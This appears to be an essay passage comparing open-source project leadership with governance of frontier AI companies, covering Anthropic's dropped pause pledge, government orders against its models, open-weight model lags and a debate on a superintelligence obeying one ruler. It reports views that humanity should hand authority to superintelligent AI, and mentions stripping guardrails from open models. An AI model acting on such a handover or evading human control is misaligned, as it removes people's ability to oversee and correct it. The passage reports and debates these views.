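In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Trust-appointed directors did not yet hold a majority of the board, so the decision is little evidence of how a board with such a majority would act. But it illustrates why Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were unwilling in 2017 to rely on Musk's promises.

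On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Some signers were safety researchers, and others wanted AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

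Anthropic says one company can't slow the field by stopping. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic offers to host outside evaluators but leaves other measures to the industry as a whole, arguing that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't pursue self-improving AI. Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed laws that would bind every leading laboratory. They would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.

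This position is coherent, since a pause by one laboratory might only let a less careful one take the lead. But every laboratory can make the same argument, and the critics' description is still largely accurate, because Anthropic is trying to build what it warns about. The position also makes the trustees' work harder. A written promise to pause would have given them a standard for judging the company's leaders. Without one, they must decide for themselves when a risk is too great, and then defend that judgement to founders who know far more about the technology.

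### Orders from Washington

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, something the trust has never tried to do. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, argues that the government now in practice licenses such models, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

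Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

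In June, officials showed that someone outside Anthropic could take a powerful model off the market, which is reassuring to anyone who doubts the trustees. But in the Pentagon dispute, officials punished Anthropic for trying to limit their own use of its models. Neither the trustees nor the founders could protect Anthropic from the designation, just as Torvalds's authority over Linux did not exempt him from American sanctions.

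## Whether the open-source record applies to advanced AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have trustees, safety committees and agreements with officials partly because nobody outside can copy their best models and develop them independently. Linus Torvalds has no trustees or committee above him, and Linux has done well. But anyone who dislikes his decisions can read his reasons and develop their own version of the code, and he can usually reverse a mistake before it does much damage. His record is evidence about the leaders of an AI company only to the extent that they work under similar conditions.

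| Condition | Large open-source project | Leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see how leaders decide | Mostly, in public archives | Rarely, through leaks, lawsuits and stock-market filings |
| Contributors can leave | Yes, and they can take the code | Yes, but without the model |
| Anyone can take a copy | Yes, for almost nothing | No, though rivals publish models that are some months behind |
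| Leaders can undo mistakes | Usually, by restoring an old version | Sometimes, if the model runs only on the company's computers |
| Harm stays limited | Usually, though XZ Utils was a near miss | Not if the model can help people attack others |

### Seeing decisions and being free to leave

A contributor can look up why Torvalds overruled Christoph Hellwig on Rust, but outsiders tend to learn of an AI company's hardest decisions late and by accident. The 2017 emails about who would control OpenAI came out seven years later, because of a lawsuit. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said employees were asking whether the companies could safely release some of their internal models at all. The public could learn a great deal about a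 leader's judgement from the answers, but anonymous sources reveal much less than an archive would. The companies do have one good reason for secrecy, since a full account of what a dangerous model can do might help an attacker.

OpenAI's staff were able to restore Sam Altman as CEO in 2023 by threatening to resign, because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Without such an offer, people who leave an AI company take their experience with them but not the model.

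The threat of mass resignation could also weaken as AI does more of the staff's work. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People still direct and check that work, so a mass resignation today would still seriously harm any AI company. But a leader whose AI could do all of the staff's work would have little reason to fear one, whereas Torvalds would have almost nothing to release without other people's patches.

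Anthropic's customers can also leave at any time, while the company has promised to pay for computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This gives customers influence over price and quality, but much less over danger. Leaving protects people only from harms that stop when they leave, and an attack that a model helped to carry out could still hurt someone who has never used Claude.

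### What it costs to copy a model

A fork of Linux costs almost nothing to start, but to fork a closed AI model, developers would need its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. Companies guard the weights closely, so a rival has to train its own model.

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023.

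Even that leaves out most of the research. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for models the company released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Copying may cost far less than inventing, but only if the leader's methods become known, because a competitor could then skip much of that work.

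A fork also has to keep up with the original project. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 million a day. A rival would not need to match all of this, since some of it presumably pays for serving customers. But Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, so a rival that waited a year to match it would face a bill about four times as large. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, while Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments. No group of unhappy volunteers could raise either sum, whereas the developers who started io.js needed only to publish the copy of the code they already had.

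### Open-weight models as a partial substitute

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt them. These open-weight models are the nearest thing AI has to a fork, but they are less capable than the best closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay grows between releases, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

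Other measures show similar or longer lags. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In hacking, where a lag could matter more, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months.

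How much it matters that open-weight models lag closed ones by a few months depends on how fast the closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Its figures imply that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the leaders can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long. Open-weight models could therefore stay four months behind and still fall further behind in what they can do. For now, however, open models are improving faster in Mozilla's figures.

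Releasing a model's weights also gives programmers only part of what they get with Linux. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of the training data that the usual definition of open source requires. People can modify such a model but can't rebuild it, so they depend on its maker for the next version. The maker can stop publishing at any time, and a government could ban publication. Officials in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

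Open-weight models therefore protect customers fairly well against a company that overcharges them or makes its product worse. They protect much less well against a company that wants to dominate others, because it would presumably use its best model without releasing it. Raschka compared only public models and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Publishing weights also makes mistakes harder to undo. Old copies of ordinary software help people recover from a mistake, but nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model, and Semafor notes that users can remove its guardrails. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 on the government's orders, though it can't reverse what people have already done with it. An AI company therefore can't become as safe as Linux by matching its openness, because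 letting people leave with a copy of a powerful model also lets more people misuse it.

### Five leaders in a row

Even a project with an excellent leader will need another one eventually. Suppose each leader has a 5% chance of turning out badly, regardless of how the others turned out. The chance that five in a row are all good is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one bad leader. Nobody knows the true figure, so the table shows the result for several:

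| Chance that a leader turns out badly | One leader | Five leaders | Ten leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 5%, but people escape nine bad leaders in ten | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

The last row includes only bad leaders whom people can neither remove nor leave. Open-source projects are closer to this row than to the one with the same 5% and no escape. Contributors under a bad leader may have a few unpleasant years before they fork the project and try somebody else. Where nobody can leave, one bad leader may mean bad leadership from then on, because that person can refuse to hand over power or choose an equally bad successor.

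Real leaders aren't independent draws, because a good one may choose a successor carefully, which would lower the risk for the next. But this can't be relied on. Lasse Collin ran XZ Utils honestly for years and still handed it to an attacker. People also change in office, so the arithmetic shouldn't treat a hundred-year reign as a single draw, even though it involves no handovers that could go wrong.

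### What happens when autocrats die

Countries provide better evidence than software projects about rule that people can't easily escape. It is hard to tell whether leaders affect economic growth, because a failing economy may also bring down a leader. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore studied national leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations, whose timing might depend on the economy, and had enough data for 57 deaths. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after.

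Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times. The ratio of the variation they observed to the normal variation, which they call J, was 1.312. From this they estimated θ, the change in annual growth from having a leader who is one standard deviation better. This is roughly the step from an average leader to one who is better than five in six. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the formula is

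θ = σ √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is five years. That gives 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats J was 1.621, and the effect was 2.1 points. It was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, but they had only about 22 democratic leaders in their sample and could have missed a moderate effect.

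The leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death, but other countries did worse after losing a leader. The study shows that growth depends much more on who the leader is under autocracy, not that autocrats are usually bad for growth. That dependence is a reason for caution when nobody can replace the person in charge.

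Another comparison suggests that rule by one person also slows economic growth on average. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, tried many measures of growth and of autocracy. Whenever these measures showed autocracies growing more slowly than democracies, the difference was concentrated in regimes built around one person. They could not statistically distinguish growth in dictatorships with working institutions from growth in democracies. This may be mildly encouraging about a company such as Anthropic, where no founder rules alone. Economic growth is a narrow test, though, since a government can raise incomes while treating part of its population terribly.

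### The case for one ruler

Jones and Olken also checked whether an autocrat's time in office predicted how growth changed after the death, as it might if power gradually corrupts people, and found that it didn't. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, goes much further and argues that truly secure power would make most people better.

Herd set out this view in 2026 in an online debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. The two asked what would happen if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts and revised them about ten times over a month, then published their statements while still disagreeing.

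Herd starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than ill. He thinks power has corrupted rulers mainly because they had to fight to keep it. A king who lost his throne might see his family killed, so he had reason to be ruthless. Herd argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need for his subjects' labour or land, and could make everybody rich with almost no effort.

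Such a ruler would also be better informed. Herd blames many of the worst disasters under dictators on ignorance rather than cruelty. His example is a Soviet regional official who promised Nikita Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. A superintelligence could tell its ruler the truth, and Herd expects that decades or centuries of honest advice and criticism would make a fairly decent person better.

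He also argues that spreading the power would be worse. If millions of people had AI that could design new weapons or build still stronger AI, a few would use it for mass killing, and everyone else would need a working defence against every kind of attack. The obvious way to prevent such attacks is to watch everybody all the time, but whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

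Herd puts the chance of a good outcome under one secure ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a horrible one at 1% to 10%. He stresses that he is very unsure of these figures. He prefers a small cooperative group to one person, because a group is less likely to be ruled by the wishes of an exceptionally bad individual. He would also like the public to direct that group.

### The reply

In cousin_it's view, how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and monstrous to the Congolese, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would want nothing from his subjects. cousin_it replies that people a ruler doesn't need are hardly safer, since the early United States didn't need the Native Americans either.

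He also doubts that the ruler would get honest advice, because rulers have always liked people who agree with them and would demand agreement from an AI too. A well-meaning ruler might force a religion or an ideology on everyone. If there were several rulers, those who spent the least on ordinary people would have more left to compete with the others and would tend to win.

If AI were widely distributed, cousin_it thinks defences would improve along with weapons. One person's AI might design a virus, but another's could design the cure, and governments would have the strongest AI. A commenter objected that this depends on defence winning everywhere, and would fail if even one weapon favoured the attacker. That dependence seems to be the weakest point in cousin_it's case.

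Other commenters criticised Herd's assumptions about psychology. One asked him to imagine giving absolute power to a three-year-old who would never face a difficulty they hadn't asked for. The child would be unlikely to grow into an admirable adult, and an adult ruler wouldn't obviously do better. The same commenter suspected Herd of assuming that anyone who thought for long enough would come to share his values. Another pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control the culture to stay admired. Herd called this a good point, but expected that a ruler could most easily win admiration by giving people what they wanted.

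The two debaters disagree about which of two bad options is worse, but both would rather that nobody built such an AI for now, or that developers gave it good values of its own instead of making it obey a particular person. Herd also favours wide access to AI that is too weak to threaten humanity, and thinks the next open-weight models might make the world safer.

### Which premises software can test

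Several of Herd's premises have rough equivalents in open source. Torvalds and Matt Mullenweg have both had about as much job security as anyone can in software. Torvalds has been milder since his apology in 2018, roughly as Herd predicts, but Mullenweg closed his critics' accounts. Herd thinks rivalry makes people worse, so he could reply that Mullenweg was fighting a commercial rival. Still, the two cases show that a secure position doesn't reliably improve the person holding it.

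Guido van Rossum's experience casts some doubt on the idea that rulers will keep listening to their critics. Criticism wore him out, and he resigned as Python's leader. A ruler of the world who was equally worn out could have the AI silence the critics instead of resigning.

Jia Tan did two years of good work on XZ Utils before planting a backdoor in it, which is discouraging evidence about whether people can choose a trustworthy leader in advance. Herd's argument relies less on careful selection than on most people being decent, but his estimate of a 1% to 10% risk depends heavily on who ends up in control.

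No open-source project can test the premises that matter most to either side. Every benevolent dictator has ruled people who could leave with the code, so none has had the absolute security that Herd thinks would bring out the best in a ruler. Open-source software also can't show whether distributing advanced AI widely would be catastrophic. Thousands of hard forks have done little harm, but a forked text editor can't design a weapon. Linux doesn't prove that power is safe with many people, or with one good person, because mistakes in open-source projects have done little harm.

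### Checks instead of a good ruler

Herd and cousin_it were arguing about an AI that obeys a person. In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak rejects AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise", and opposes letting a government or a few laboratories keep advanced AI to themselves. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

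Barak starts from a passage in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagines a future economy where AI systems hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Amodei offered this as one tentative possibility, but Barak thinks an AI in that position would be like a parent deciding how to reward or punish its children. He argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. He also warns that governments have long used threats, including real ones such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away people's freedom.

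The history of software gives him some support. Contributors to Linux can restrain its leader by leaving, but where people can't leave, formal checks have to provide all the restraint. The record of Python's elected council suggests that a group under such checks can still make hard decisions, at least when it has months to make them.

Barak is less convincing on how to keep power spread out. He takes hope from the programmers of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers to replace IBM's giant machines, and largely got their way. But he admits that AI is moving towards larger data centres and higher costs. He says people and legislators can choose a different path, but doesn't explain how they would pay for it. He also doesn't answer Herd's worry about weapons that favour the attacker.

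### Handing decisions to the AI itself

The same passage from Amodei's essay came up again in a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once an AI makes safer decisions than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical, and they compare doing so to giving up driving once self-driving cars cause fewer accidents.

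Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February Amodei had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, though he did not name Anthropic. Altman, who did not name Anthropic either, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to Castro.

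Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that a central authority might decide faster, but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He would slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds stronger AI with too little human supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

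His charge against his rivals has some merit, since OpenAI and Meta also build systems that do more and more of people's work. His distinction is also sound, but a long series of delegated tasks can amount to government if nobody can take them back. Torvalds delegates most decisions about Linux, yet he remains in charge because he can still refuse or remove a change. That power depends on somebody being able to tell good work from bad. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science. If a hospital let an AI choose treatments for so long that none of its doctors could judge the choices, the hospital could still legally overrule the AI, but it would have no sound basis for deciding when to do so.
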